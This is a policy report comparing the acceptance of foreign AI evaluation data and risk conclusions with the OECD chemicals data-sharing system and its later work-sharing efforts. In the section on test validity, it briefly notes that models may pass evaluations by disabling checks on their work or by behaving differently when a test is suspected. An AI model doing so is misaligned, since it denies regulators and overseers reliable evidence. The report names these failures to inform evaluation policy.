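# Accepting Foreign AI Test Data and Accepting Foreign Risk Conclusions

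## What can be accepted: test data, risk conclusions and decisions

Regulators often have to decide about a product already tested in another country. They can accept the foreign test data, meaning the recorded results and the method, settings and logs needed to interpret and check them, and then judge for themselves whether the product is safe enough. Or they can accept the foreign risk conclusion, which is what officials abroad judged, from those data and other evidence, about how much risk the product poses and whether that risk is acceptable. Governments have faced this choice for decades with chemicals, food additives, medicines and aircraft. They now face it with artificial intelligence, because a few countries build most of the advanced models and nearly every country uses them.

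Suppose a company trains a language model called Osprey. A public AI institute in the company's home country (the testing jurisdiction) tests whether Osprey can help people break into computer systems. Officials there study the results, and the government lets the company sell the model. The company then offers Osprey in a second country (the receiving jurisdiction) and gives that country's government a file with everything the first government produced. The file contains at least six different things that the receiving jurisdiction could accept, and a government could sensibly stop after any of them.

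### How testers look for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful or help a person do it. The usual concerns are cyberattacks and the making of chemical or biological weapons. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes the main kinds. In an automated assessment, testers ask different models the same set of questions and compare their scores. In red-teaming, experts try to draw out a model's harmful abilities and break its safeguards by interacting with it. A human uplift study compares what people can do with the model to what they can do with existing tools such as internet search. An agent evaluation gives the model tools and a longer task to carry out on its own.

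A good score on an automated test is fairly weak evidence of danger. The institute's researchers tracked models on 101 microbiology questions between 2021 and 2023 and saw accuracy rise from about 5% to 60%, but answering questions is a long way from making a weapon. Uplift studies come closer to what a regulator wants to know, but few governments mention them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found uplift testing only twice in its sample of documents, once in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and once in that same British text.

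### From the test to the legal decision

The six things in Osprey's file are the test, the recorded result, a capability assessment, a risk assessment, a judgment of acceptability and a legal decision. Each depends on the ones before it, so a government that accepts one also accepts all the earlier ones.

Even accepting only the test, as a fair test of the right model, takes a good deal of trust. The receiving jurisdiction has to trust that the tasks measured what the testers meant to measure, and that the elicitation (the prompting, tools and tuning used to bring out what a model can do) was good enough. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by NAAIMES, an international network of government AI bodies, lists other ways a test can go wrong. A model may score well by finding the answers online or disabling the checks on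 its work. It may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, even if it never mentions being tested.

A receiving jurisdiction would certainly also want to know whether the AI company, a vendor it picked or a government institute ran the test. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticizes AI safety claims for resting entirely on the first two kinds of tester. "Entirely" is too strong, since government institutes also evaluate AI systems.

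The recorded result comes next. Suppose Osprey gets 83 of 100 questions right. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry, uses this same score as an example. If the testers had drawn a different set of similar questions, the score could plausibly have landed anywhere from 74% to 89% (a 95% confidence interval), so a rival model that scored 87% might be no better. The 83% is therefore not much use on its own. NAAIMES wants evaluators to keep the full logs of inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and the settings. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

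Anyone who accepts the recorded result trusts that the record is true and complete, often without seeing all of it. ISED advises evaluators to withhold weapons-related questions, working methods for defeating safeguards, and test items that could leak into the training of later models. Governments may get more than the public does, under controls, but in practice they may still be accepting a description of the data rather than the data itself.

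The capability assessment infers from test scores what a model can do in practice, for example that Osprey gives a novice real help with a cyberattack. It is the AI counterpart of a hazard assessment, which identifies the harm something can cause before considering who is exposed. Accepting it means trusting the testers' inference as well as their numbers. In an early study, the UK AI Safety Institute and the security firm Trail of Bits split a cyberattack into discrete tasks and scored language models on each against expert performance. They concluded that the models might make a novice more capable on a limited number of tasks. Because the study had no baseline of people working without a model, a foreign reader could accept every score and still not accept that conclusion.

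A risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, given actual use, exposure and safeguards. Much of this depends on local conditions, such as who will have access to Osprey, whether hospitals and power companies keep their software up to date, and whether the model still refuses harmful requests in the languages people there speak. A jurisdiction that accepts a foreign risk assessment therefore assumes that its own conditions are similar to those in the country where the assessment was made.

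The judgment of acceptability is about whether the risk is worth bearing rather than how big it is. A jurisdiction that accepts another government's judgment is trusting that government's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. The testing jurisdiction may also have had its own reasons to be lenient, since in this example the company that profits from Osprey pays its taxes there.

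The last thing a government can accept is the regulatory decision, the legal act that allows, restricts or refuses the product. A government that adopts a foreign decision relies on foreign law and on foreign officials remaining diligent. If the company updates Osprey next month, someone in the testing jurisdiction has to notice and reopen the case.

### The chain in symbols

Write x for the test data, R(x) for a jurisdiction's own estimate of the risk given those data, and T for its risk tolerance. A jurisdiction approves the product when R(x) ≤ T. With 1 for the testing jurisdiction and 2 for the receiving one, the options look like this:

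- If the receiving jurisdiction accepts only the data, it approves when R₂(x) ≤ T₂. The x is foreign, while R and T stay at home.
- If it accepts the foreign risk assessment and keeps its own tolerance, it approves when R₁(x) ≤ T₂.
- If it accepts the foreign verdict, it approves whenever R₁(x) ≤ T₁. It has imported both R and T, and nothing in the test is its own.

Two governments can reach opposite decisions from the same data without either making a mistake. If both would estimate the risk the same way and the testing jurisdiction is at least as strict as the receiving one (T₁ ≤ T₂), the receiving jurisdiction can adopt the testing jurisdiction's approvals without harm, because it would have granted them itself. This does not hold for refusals, because the more lenient government might have approved what the stricter one refused.

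The notation simplifies the real process in two ways. R depends on local facts about exposure and safeguards as well as on x. Also, x is not neutral, because the testing jurisdiction chose what to measure. If its institute never tested Osprey on biology, x contains no biology results for the receiving jurisdiction to interpret.

A bigger difficulty is that AI regulators have no common unit for R. Rules tend to use a capability threshold instead, a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards, submit to further review or halt. Whoever sets such a threshold has in effect estimated the risk at that level and decided how much of it to bear, so a government that copies the threshold also copies some of R and T. There may be few thresholds to copy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that jurisdictions converge on naming evaluation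 mechanisms but not on stating thresholds.

### Harmonisation, equivalence and mutual recognition

Trade negotiators use three terms for ways of handling differences like these, and people often mix them up. Harmonisation makes two differing standards the same. Equivalence leaves both standards as they are but treats them as interchangeable because they achieve similar results. Mutual recognition is an agreement between governments to accept some part of each other's regulatory work, anything from a test report to a standard.

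The definitions follow TACD (2001), a briefing paper from a transatlantic coalition of consumer groups that distrusted the practice. The coalition's main concern was equivalence. Suppose one country requires a textile to withstand 200°C before it catches fire and another requires only 180°C. If negotiators define "equivalent" as within ten percent, cloth that withstands only 180°C can enter the stricter country, even though that country's rule still requires 200°C. TACD was a lobby, but its arithmetic is right, and in the notation above, the result is that T₁ is accepted where T₂ is required.

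Mutual recognition can be limited to testing. In five of its six sectors, the 1998 agreement between the United States and the European Community let a body in the exporting country test products against the importing country's standards, so the importing country still decided how much risk to tolerate. TACD found this version the least objectionable. It also reported that EU regulators had conceded that mutual recognition should never extend to product approvals, because that would give domestic authority to foreigners. That is a second-hand account from opponents of such deals, and the EU did apply mutual recognition to standards as well as testing inside its own common market.

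*Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) makes the ambitious proposal that other markets, such as the United States or Asia, recognise models approved under the EU's AI Act. Markets would first need shared baseline requirements for safety and ethics, and establishing these would be much of the hard work.

### What the AI institutes do, and where they stop

Osprey's invented testers have real counterparts. Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes in 2023, and 11 jurisdictions now have one or something similar, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) notes that one consequential choice for Germany is what happens when the institute's researchers uncover a serious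 risk. That choice concerns the later links of the chain, over which most institutes have no authority.

The UK AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, for example, tests leading models before release and informs ministers and companies, but it is not a regulator. In 2024 it wrote that its goal was not to designate any system as "safe" and that it was not responsible for developers' release decisions. A foreign government could not adopt such an institute's verdict on Osprey, because the institute would not have issued one. The EU's AI Office is an exception. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, an earlier essay on the same OECD site, it can request information from developers and apply sanctions.

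Even test data depend on access to the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, stress that the British institute cannot compel companies to share models. In September 2026, according to press reports they cite, the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

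Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, here "the Network"), with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members use the Network to compare testing methods, and they finished their first best-practice guidance in July 2026. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute expects agreement on best practice to make evaluations more comparable.

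The NAAIMES guidance covers only automated evaluations, not red-teaming, agent evaluations or uplift studies. It also leaves out the interpretation of results. Within the chain, the members have agreed only on how to run and record one kind of test. One shouldn't read too much into the omission, since this was a first document, written for outside evaluators rather than regulators.

### The claim about AI

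Recent diplomatic texts also mostly deal with sharing test data rather than accepting foreign risk conclusions or decisions. Nine governments and nine companies signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. They promised to publish non-sensitive findings in a standardized format and to build a shared repository. The safety standards are to be those "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" would let a government adopt a foreign standard, but the text does not require this. A month earlier, in the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries agreed to work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices, which falls well short of accepting each other's conclusions.

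In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, went further and asked UN members to consider a new international body that would convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. Agreed thresholds would make part of T shared. But the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed the call, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

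The claim to test is that, for AI, accepting test data is the only feasible form of acceptance. The argument for it is that governments set different capability thresholds and tolerate different amounts of risk, so a conclusion based on one government's threshold and risk tolerance does not settle the matter for another. The obvious precedent is the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system for chemicals, whose participants must accept each other's qualifying safety studies for assessment but make their own decisions. Accepting only test data would still bring considerable benefits. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that standardised evaluations would cut companies' costs across borders even where the rules built on them differ.

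The claim may be too optimistic about data. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that without standard methods, the results of red-teaming and benchmarks are difficult to verify or reproduce, and a government can hardly accept data it cannot check. The claim may also be too pessimistic about conclusions, since differing tolerances are no obstacle when the foreign government is stricter. Finally, it assumes that every receiving jurisdiction can work out R(x) for itself. A country with no AI institute and few specialists could receive Osprey's complete logs and still be unable to do so, in which case it may have to choose between accepting a foreign risk conclusion and having none.

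## The OECD chemicals agreement: shared test data, national decisions

Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) binds the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them wealthy countries, and seven non-members. They must accept a study if an inspected laboratory in a participating country tested the chemical using the agreed methods and quality rules. The system covers laboratory and field studies of industrial chemicals, pesticides, medicines, cosmetics and additives to food and animal feed, but not studies on human subjects.

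According to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co‑operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*, the organisation's first work on chemicals, from 1971, dealt with single substances such as mercury, and in 1973 its members jointly decided to restrict polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs). That regulatory decision came eight years before they agreed to share test data. By the mid-1970s, thousands of new chemical products were reaching the market every year, and members could see that going substance by substance was too slow, so they turned to common methods for testing and assessing chemicals. The OECD attributes the change to workload and does not suggest that members disagreed about how much risk to tolerate.

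### Fraud in the 1970s and Good Laboratory Practice

Governments also had reason to doubt the studies they were getting, because in the 1970s some of them discovered that testing laboratories had submitted fraudulent ones (OECD, 2015). A regulator usually sees only a report, which can look normal even if the rats it describes never existed. A regulator in another country can't easily inspect the laboratory to check.

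The US Food and Drug Administration published rules for non-clinical laboratories in 1976. According to the OECD, those rules were the basis for its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), which experts from 17 countries and three international bodies drew up under US leadership.

GLP is mostly about management and record-keeping. It defines the responsibilities of the laboratory's managers, study staff and quality assurance staff, and sets minimum standards for premises, equipment, written procedures, raw data, reports and archives. The archives matter most for catching fraud, because an inspector can trace the results of a study that ended years ago back to the original records. Fraud is still possible, but it is harder because a laboratory inventing a study would also have to invent a consistent archive.

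The Principles do not cover the scientific approach of a test or the substance under test. The OECD considers this a strength because the current version, from 1997, still fits kinds of tests that nobody had in mind then. But a laboratory could follow GLP fully and still measure something useless, so MAD also needs agreement on methods, which the OECD's Test Guidelines provide.

### The three Council Acts

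The OECD's governing Council can adopt Recommendations, which carry only political weight, and Decisions, which legally bind every member that does not abstain, as the OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data* explains. MAD rests on three Council acts, from 1981, 1989 and 1997.

The OECD Council adopted the *Decision concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data in the Assessment of Chemicals* on 12 May 1981. The Decision requires members to accept, "for purposes of assessment", data from tests that follow the OECD Test Guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). A second part only recommends that members use these standards in their own testing. A country could therefore keep using its own methods at home, but it could no longer reject a foreign study that used the OECD's.

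The weak point of the 1981 Decision was that it left open how anyone would check a laboratory's claim to follow GLP. It instructed the OECD to work on common ways of assuring compliance, and in 1983 the Council adopted a recommendation on recognising one another's checks, according to guidance from the OECD (1995). Members had to accept one another's data for eight years before the 1989 act obliged them to monitor compliance through laboratory inspections and audits of individual studies. According to the Government of Canada, the 1989 act also limited the duty to accept data to data from countries that had set up a monitoring authority.

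The 1997 act lets countries outside the OECD join the Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system in stages. Membership of MAD also doesn't depend on belonging to a closer union such as the European Union. In *Being signed up to the OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement* (2019), an inspector at Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, pointed out that the United Kingdom had signed up as a country in its own right, so leaving the European Union would not affect other participants' duty to accept data from British laboratories.

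### One study, from the laboratory to a foreign regulator

Suppose a company wants to sell its new weedkiller in Japan and pays a laboratory in Brazil to test how poisonous it is when swallowed. Both countries take part in MAD.

To answer this question with a method that Japan will recognise, the laboratory could use Test Guideline 425, the up-and-down procedure. Technicians dose one animal at a time, raising the dose for the next animal if the last one survived and lowering it if it died, until the results are good enough to estimate the lethal dose. The guideline comes with a computer program that helps with the statistics.

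Agreeing on such a method takes years. The OECD's *Draft Decision of the Council Supplementing the Decision of the Council* (2006) sets out the history of several guidelines. Usually one country leads the work and writes a draft, other countries and industry comment on it, and the member countries' national coordinators must approve it before it goes through the committees to the Council. Some methods also go through a ring test, in which several laboratories try the same method and compare results. Once the Council adopts a guideline, it becomes part of the 1981 Decision, and the duty to accept data extends to studies that use it. Between 1981 and early 2006, the Council adopted 104 new or updated guidelines. The AI institutes' first joint guidance, on automated evaluations, is an early attempt to agree on a method for one kind of AI test.

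The OECD keeps reopening finished guidelines because a mistake in a shared method affects everyone who uses it. For example, the OECD first adopted the up-and-down procedure in 1998, and computer simulations of its performance led to a revised version in 2001. In January 2003, OECD staff noticed errors in the decision logic of the procedure's software and asked the US Environmental Protection Agency, which had written the software, to help fix them.

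Another case in the same document counts more strongly against the idea that data are neutral and only conclusions are political. In 1997 the national coordinators agreed to revise the test of how far a chemical slows the growth of freshwater algae. Norway led the work and proposed average growth rate as the only measure of harm. Several members wanted to include two others, the area under the growth curve and the final mass of algae. Experts argued about it by email throughout 2001 without agreeing. The coordinators did not approve a version until 2004, after a special meeting in Washington, and it reached the Council in March 2006. The choice matters because each measure can give a different toxicity figure for the same flask of algae. In the earlier notation, the members settled a little of R, the estimate of risk, when they decided what would count as x, the data.

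The laboratory in Brazil runs the study under GLP and archives the records. Its own statement that it did so is not enough, so each country with GLP laboratories has a monitoring programme in which government inspectors visit the laboratories periodically and audit some of their studies at random. In most countries a laboratory applies to join the programme, but in others the inspectors can visit any laboratory that claims to follow GLP.

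Japan also needs a reason to trust Brazil's inspectors, so people from other countries' monitoring programmes evaluate each national programme, normally every ten years according to the OECD. A team of two or three reviews the programme's documents and then watches its staff carry out a full laboratory inspection, including the audits of studies. The team reports to the OECD's working group on Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), which consists of the heads of the national monitoring authorities.

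One visit every ten years is a rather small sample, and inspectors presumably take more care when foreign colleagues are watching. A visit can establish that the programme exists, follows the common procedures and has inspectors who know how to inspect a laboratory, but not that a particular study was conducted honestly. To check individual studies, the system depends on Brazil's own inspections between visits and on a provision of the 1989 act that lets one country ask another about a specific laboratory when it has good reason.

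The Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system saves a lot of work. If 40 countries each had to check laboratories in the 39 others, they would have up to 1,560 relationships to maintain. Under MAD, there are 40 national programmes, and each gets a visit once a decade.

Japan's regulator has to accept the weedkiller study if the study followed the Test Guideline, the laboratory complied with GLP, and Brazil's monitoring programme has passed its OECD evaluation and covers pesticides. If Japan rejected the study anyway, the company could report this to the OECD's staff, as the OECD encourages companies to do. Beyond that, the OECD relies on the binding force of the Decision and on peer pressure among governments.

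### Where the duty to accept ends

"Acceptance" here means only that Japan can't ask the company to repeat the study once it has received it. How Japan interprets the results is "its own prerogative", in the OECD's words. Japan may consider the lethal dose found in the Brazilian study alarming even if Brazil did not. It may reach its own view of the risk and refuse to let the weedkiller in. The 2015 questions and answers state explicitly that no government has to accept a product just because its tests complied with GLP.

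Japan also decides which data it needs. Some countries, for instance, don't require a study of the effects of inhaling a chemical. If a company submits one anyway, the receiving government must not demand a repeat, but it can decide whether and how to use the study in its assessment.

The OECD says a receiving government can always ask for further tests if it needs more information for a decision or if results conflict. This could weaken the agreement's ban on repeat tests. Further tests differ from repeats in principle, but a regulator who distrusts a foreign study could ask for a slightly different one, with a longer exposure or in another species, and describe it as additional information. This would cost the company about as much as a repeat. The ban probably works best where the Test Guidelines are detailed enough for everyone to recognise a repeat.

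MAD also leaves governments free to use studies that don't meet its standards, including older studies from before a guideline existed, studies with new methods, and any other work they consider scientifically valid. The agreement therefore sets a minimum that regulators must accept, and two regulators who both follow it can still have different evidence about the same chemical. The formula for accepting only data, R₂(x) ≤ T₂, omits this difference because it uses the same x for both governments.

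The agreement does not give companies a single worldwide approval, but a government gives up very little by joining. It keeps its risk tolerance, its assessment methods and its power to refuse approval, and loses only the right to insist that tests be done in its own laboratories. Governments also use the common data to share some hazard assessments, but the agreement does not require them to accept those assessments.

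### How newcomers join

A country outside the OECD joins first as a provisional adherent. It must then accept qualifying data from the countries already in the system, but they don't have to accept its data. While it builds its own monitoring programme, its officials can attend the working group's meetings and training courses and observe evaluations of other countries. When the programme is ready, a team evaluates it. If the working group is satisfied, the Council can invite the country to become a full adherent, with the same rights and duties as OECD members, according to the OECD's page on adherence.

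The order puts the burden on the newcomer. Until outsiders have seen its inspectors at work, other countries don't have to rely on them, and its laboratories can't count on selling their studies abroad. This gives the government a good reason to complete the process. The order also lets a country with no laboratories of its own accept foreign data from the start, which may be more useful to a small regulator than having its own data accepted abroad.

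According to an OECD table, countries have to accept another country's test data only if that country's monitoring programme has passed an evaluation. This applies even to OECD members. Some members lack such a programme, and they must accept data from members that have one, even though those members need not accept theirs.

Approval also covers only the kinds of product that a country's monitoring programme inspects. If its inspectors deal only with industrial chemicals, other participants need not accept its pesticide studies, but it must still accept pesticide studies from participants whose inspectors cover them. If inspectors from a participating country visit a laboratory in a country outside MAD and find everything in order, other participants still need not accept the laboratory's data, because acceptance depends on the inspectorate of the laboratory's own country.

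In 2015, six countries outside the OECD were full adherents: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa. Thailand has since joined them, and the OECD still listed these seven in November 2025. The OECD itself grew from 34 members in 2015 to 37 by the time of its 2019 cost study. The OECD mentions China, Indonesia and Russia among the economies with a growing share of world chemical production, but none of the three is a full adherent.

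Regulators don't have to accept data from outside the MAD system, and some require data from within it. *Common issues*, a page of UK government advice to companies that want to run clinical trials, says the pivotal non-clinical studies behind an application must come from a MAD country. MAD itself would let Britain accept other studies. On 4 November 2026 the MHRA published guidance on when it might do so, according to EconoTimes' *MHRA May Review Non-OECD Non-Clinical Data in Individual Trial Applications*. The standard for pivotal evidence stays the same, but the agency may consider findings from outside the OECD framework case by case, taking into account who would take part in the trial and how ill they are. A regulator with no foreign inspectorate to rely on has to do more of the checking itself, and the MHRA also plans to inspect testing facilities that often appear in British applications.

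### What the system saves

In 2019 the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimated that its Environment, Health and Safety Programme, of which MAD is the core, saves governments and industry a net EUR 309 million or so a year. The estimate relies on a comparison with a hypothetical scenario in which the programme does not exist.

In April 2018, the OECD surveyed governments and the industries that make pesticides, biocides (such as disinfectants) and industrial chemicals. It then compared the cost of testing under the programme with the cost if each country or region had developed slightly different test methods and laboratory rules. Based on the industry surveys, it assumed that without the programme a second country would refuse 30% of the data on industrial chemicals and 35% of the data on pesticides and biocides, and companies would have to repeat those tests.

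The calculation for pesticides is short. Let N be the number of new pesticides a year, C the cost of testing one, m the number of regional markets in which companies sell it, and r the share of data that each further region would refuse. The annual saving is then

N × C × r × (m − 1).

Savings on new pesticides come to EUR 206.9 million, about two-thirds of all savings in the study, based on 11 pesticides, EUR 21.5 million of tests for each, 3.5 regions and a refusal rate of 35%.

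| Item | EUR million a year |
|---|---|
| No repeat testing of pesticides | 206.9 |
| No repeat testing of biocides | 61.3 |
| Less testing of new industrial chemicals | 44.7 |
| No repeat testing of existing industrial chemicals | 0.8 |
| Common format for governments' pesticide reviews | 2.2 |
| Common format for companies' pesticide dossiers | 2.0 |
| Total savings | 317.9 |
| Costs of the programme | 8.4 |
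| Net savings | 309.5 |

The figure for new industrial chemicals includes nearly EUR 5 million from computer models and comparisons with similar chemicals, which let companies skip some tests. The study also estimates that the programme spares about 32,700 laboratory animals a year, counting only tests of new industrial chemicals.

The result depends heavily on the refusal rate, r. Halving the 35% rate for pesticides would halve the pesticide saving. The OECD considers its refusal rates conservative because it doubts that countries would accept 65% to 70% of data produced by methods other than their own. That seems reasonable, but the rates come from companies that benefit from the system, and they were estimating how often data would be refused without it, a situation they have not faced since 1981.

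Even if foreign regulators refused only 10% of the data in every category, the same formulas would give net savings of roughly EUR 90 million a year, against costs of about EUR 8 million. The study is therefore good evidence that the savings far exceed the costs, but weaker evidence that the savings are EUR 309 million rather than half or twice that.

Some omissions lower the estimate. The study leaves out medicines, which need extensive non-clinical testing, and the sales that companies lose while they wait for repeat tests. Industry sources told the OECD that avoiding such delays could be worth about as much as avoiding the tests themselves. Two assumptions raise the estimate, namely that a company selling a new product in one region sells it in all the others, and that no regulator ever demands a repeat test with MAD in place. Because of the second assumption, the study can't be used to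 show that governments keep their promise.

The OECD's 2010 report estimated the savings at EUR 177 million a year, so the 2019 figure is about 75% higher. Much of the increase comes from counting more products and more markets, rather than from regulators becoming more willing to accept each other's data. The 2019 study counted biocides for the first time, which added EUR 61 million. It also assumed 3.5 regional markets for pesticides, where the 2010 report had assumed three. With three, the pesticide saving would have been about EUR 166 million, not far above the EUR 156 million estimated in 2010.

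The study doesn't measure health or safety. The OECD says that MAD's main aim is to help governments protect people and the environment, and that saving money comes second. It would be harder to study whether MAD leads regulators to make better decisions, because that would mean comparing the harm from chemicals with and without MAD, when only one of those systems exists.

A government that accepts foreign tests on a pesticide can still draw its own conclusions at little extra cost, at least if it already employs the toxicologists. According to the study, the tests for a new pesticide cost EUR 21.5 million. Reviewing the full file and writing a report takes a government about 1.95 person-years, which the OECD prices at about EUR 168,000. A second government that accepted the tests and also adopted the first government's review, without doing any work of its own, would save less than 1% more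 than one that accepted only the tests. A government that starts from another country's report, written in the common OECD format, still spends nearly half the usual time on its own review.

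## Attempts to share chemical assessments and approvals

Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) spares companies from repeating tests, but each government still has to assess the chemical itself. According to the OECD's *Annex A. Responses from the survey of governments and industry*, governments that answered a 2018 survey received an average of 332 notifications of new industrial chemicals a year and spent about 457 hours on each assessment report. They thought having another OECD country's assessment of the same chemical would save 35% of that time, or about 160 hours. At the survey's average staff cost of EUR 45 an hour, that is roughly EUR 7,200 per chemical.

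Companies had wanted more than this since the early 1990s. Before making or importing a new chemical, a company had to send a separate file, called a notification, to each country's regulator and wait for each one to decide. The Business and Industry Advisory Committee, which represents companies at the OECD, proposed a system called Mutual Acceptance of Notifications, under which a company could eventually use one notification to enter many markets. The committee challenged governments to have the system running by 2005.

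### Comparing assessments of the same chemicals

Regulators wanted to know how much their assessments differed before relying on each other's. Between 2001 and 2004, officials from seven countries, including Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States, exchanged their assessments of 12 chemicals, nine of lesser concern and three more hazardous. The OECD's *New Chemical Assessment Comparisons and Implications for Work Sharing* (2004) describes the results.

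The regulators handled a chemical's physical properties and environmental fate in similar ways. They differed in what data their laws required, whether they used predicted values, and whether they expressed the risk as a number or in words.

Hazard assessment looked like the easiest part to share because the countries' methods were comparable. The participants agreed that governments looking at the same hazard data should "ideally" be able to concur on several factors. The sample was small, and for three of the first nine chemicals, only Canada and the United States had assessments to compare. Exposure assessment was a bigger obstacle, and national laws also limited what each government's assessment could cover.

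### The 2003 plan for accepting decisions

While the comparisons were going on, an OECD expert group worked out how full mutual acceptance might operate. Environment Canada and Health Canada's *Finding Common Ground* (2004) describes the plan. One country would make or accept a hazard assessment, and the others would review it until they agreed on the hazard. When the company notified a second country of the chemical, officials there would check whether the planned uses and volume were the same as in the first. They would accept the first country's risk decision if both matched, and otherwise make their own risk assessment.

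Two governments can agree completely on a chemical's hazard and still need different decisions, because the volume sold may differ between their countries. Suppose Canada and Australia both accept a hazard assessment that finds a new dye does no harm to river life below 10 micrograms per litre. Canadian officials expect the dye to reach 2 micrograms per litre in rivers. The company plans to sell eight times as much in Australia. If everything else is the same, the concentration there will be 16 micrograms per litre, which is above the safe level.

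Exposure could still differ where uses and volumes matched. The same quantity of dye does more harm in a small river than in a large one, and more where sewage treatment is poor. The expert group's test was simple enough for officials to apply, but it left out some local conditions that determine risk.

The plan also had no separate step for comparing risk tolerances. If uses and volumes matched, the second country would adopt both the first country's estimate of the risk and its judgment of whether that risk was acceptable. The group wanted this to happen "within an equivalence framework", which presumably meant that governments would first confirm that their standards of protection were similar. The Canadian departments endorsed mutual acceptance as a long-term goal, but in the same strategy they promised that Canada would keep its sovereign right to decide on new chemicals. It seems Canada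 could do both only if it could turn down a foreign decision.

### How the Parallel Process works

What began in 2005 was more modest. The OECD started a two-year pilot of the Parallel Process, in which governments share a hazard assessment and make their own decisions. It is parallel in the sense that companies can choose it instead of the ordinary national procedures, which continue alongside it. The OECD (2006) describes three roles:

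- The lead jurisdiction receives the notification first and writes the hazard assessment.
- A secondary jurisdiction comments on the draft and receives its own notification once the assessment is final.
- An observer receives information and can comment informally, but cannot affect the timing or content.

Suppose the dye company picks Canada as lead, Australia as secondary and Japan as observer. Each government has to agree to take part, and signs a new letter for every chemical. The company also authorises the governments to share its information with each other, because a notification can contain trade secrets.

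The governments then must decide what evidence they need. The company proposes a "predetermined set of information" covering the dye's physical and chemical properties, what happens to it in the environment, and its effects on wildlife and human health. It can offer tests of the dye itself, tests of closely related chemicals, or computer predictions. It can also argue that an item is unnecessary. Canada chairs the meetings and records what the governments accept, what they waive and where they still disagree. Under MAD, by contrast, each government decides for itself which studies it needs.

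Next, the company submits its notification to Canada, and Canada's legal deadline starts to run. Canadian officials draft the hazard assessment, or review one that the company has written, and send it to Australia for comment. Consulting Australia doesn't pause this deadline, so if the comments come late, Canada goes ahead with its own decision. Once the hazard assessment is final, the company sends it to Australia with the Australian forms and fees, and Australia's deadline starts to run.

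Australia can use the Canadian hazard assessment in its own risk assessment, but Australian officials still estimate how much of the dye will reach the country's workers, consumers and rivers, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Canada may also circulate its risk assessment, which Australian officials may consider but don't have to follow.

In the earlier notation, let H₁(x) be the lead's hazard assessment based on the test data x, and let E₂ be exposure in the receiving jurisdiction. The receiving jurisdiction approves the chemical when

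R₂(H₁(x), E₂) ≤ T₂.

This approach falls between accepting only the data and accepting a foreign risk assessment. The receiving jurisdiction accepts foreign experts' findings on what the chemical can do, then has its own experts assess what it will do locally. The equivalent for an AI model would be to accept a foreign capability assessment, then estimate domestically who could misuse the model and how well safeguards would stop them.

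Under the procedures summarised by the OECD (2012), no government has to agree even with the lead's hazard assessment, and any participating government, or the company, can leave at any stage. This makes joining easy for governments, but it gives companies less reason to use the process. Australia, for example, could leave after months of meetings, and the company would then have to go through the ordinary Australian procedure. A secondary country also normally waits for the lead to finish, so a company in a hurry might do better to notify every country separately at the start.

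### What came of the pilot

There is little evidence on the pilot's results. In 2012 the OECD reported that both industry and governments had benefited during the pilot, and that the experience had led to fuller guidance and a more consistent procedure. It did not quantify the benefits or say how many chemicals had gone through the process, so it is unclear whether companies used it regularly or hardly at all. Environment Canada's *New Substances Program International Activities Inventory* (2006) mentions questionnaires for companies and governments on the lessons of the pilot, but the OECD's 2012 summary includes none of the answers.

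The evidence of sharing between pairs of countries is better. Australian law allowed the regulator to accept assessment reports from selected countries, including Canada. Environment Canada reported that by 2006 Australian officials were using Canadian reports in their decisions and companies were saving up to 40% of the Australian fees. The fee reduction gave companies a definite reason to submit the foreign report, an incentive the Parallel Process seems to have lacked.

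Canada also used the US inventory of substances in commerce to decide how much evidence to require for a chemical. It kept a list of chemicals that were on that inventory but not known to be in use in Canada. A company bringing one of these to Canada still had to notify the government but faced reduced requirements, and Canada still made the decision itself.

### Did the OECD give up on accepting decisions?

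Doa and Schweer, writing for the Environmental Defense Fund, say that the OECD "walked away from" mutual acceptance of risk-based decisions on new chemicals. According to them, participants concluded that these decisions depend too much on national conditions for another country to adopt them automatically. Countries have different laws and require different data. They also use chemicals differently, so the people and places exposed differ.

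The fund, an American environmental group, is a party to the dispute. It published the article as the last in a series arguing against a Republican proposal in Congress to make more use of foreign approvals, so its account of the OECD's history is part of that argument. Doa and Schweer do not name an OECD decision to abandon mutual acceptance.

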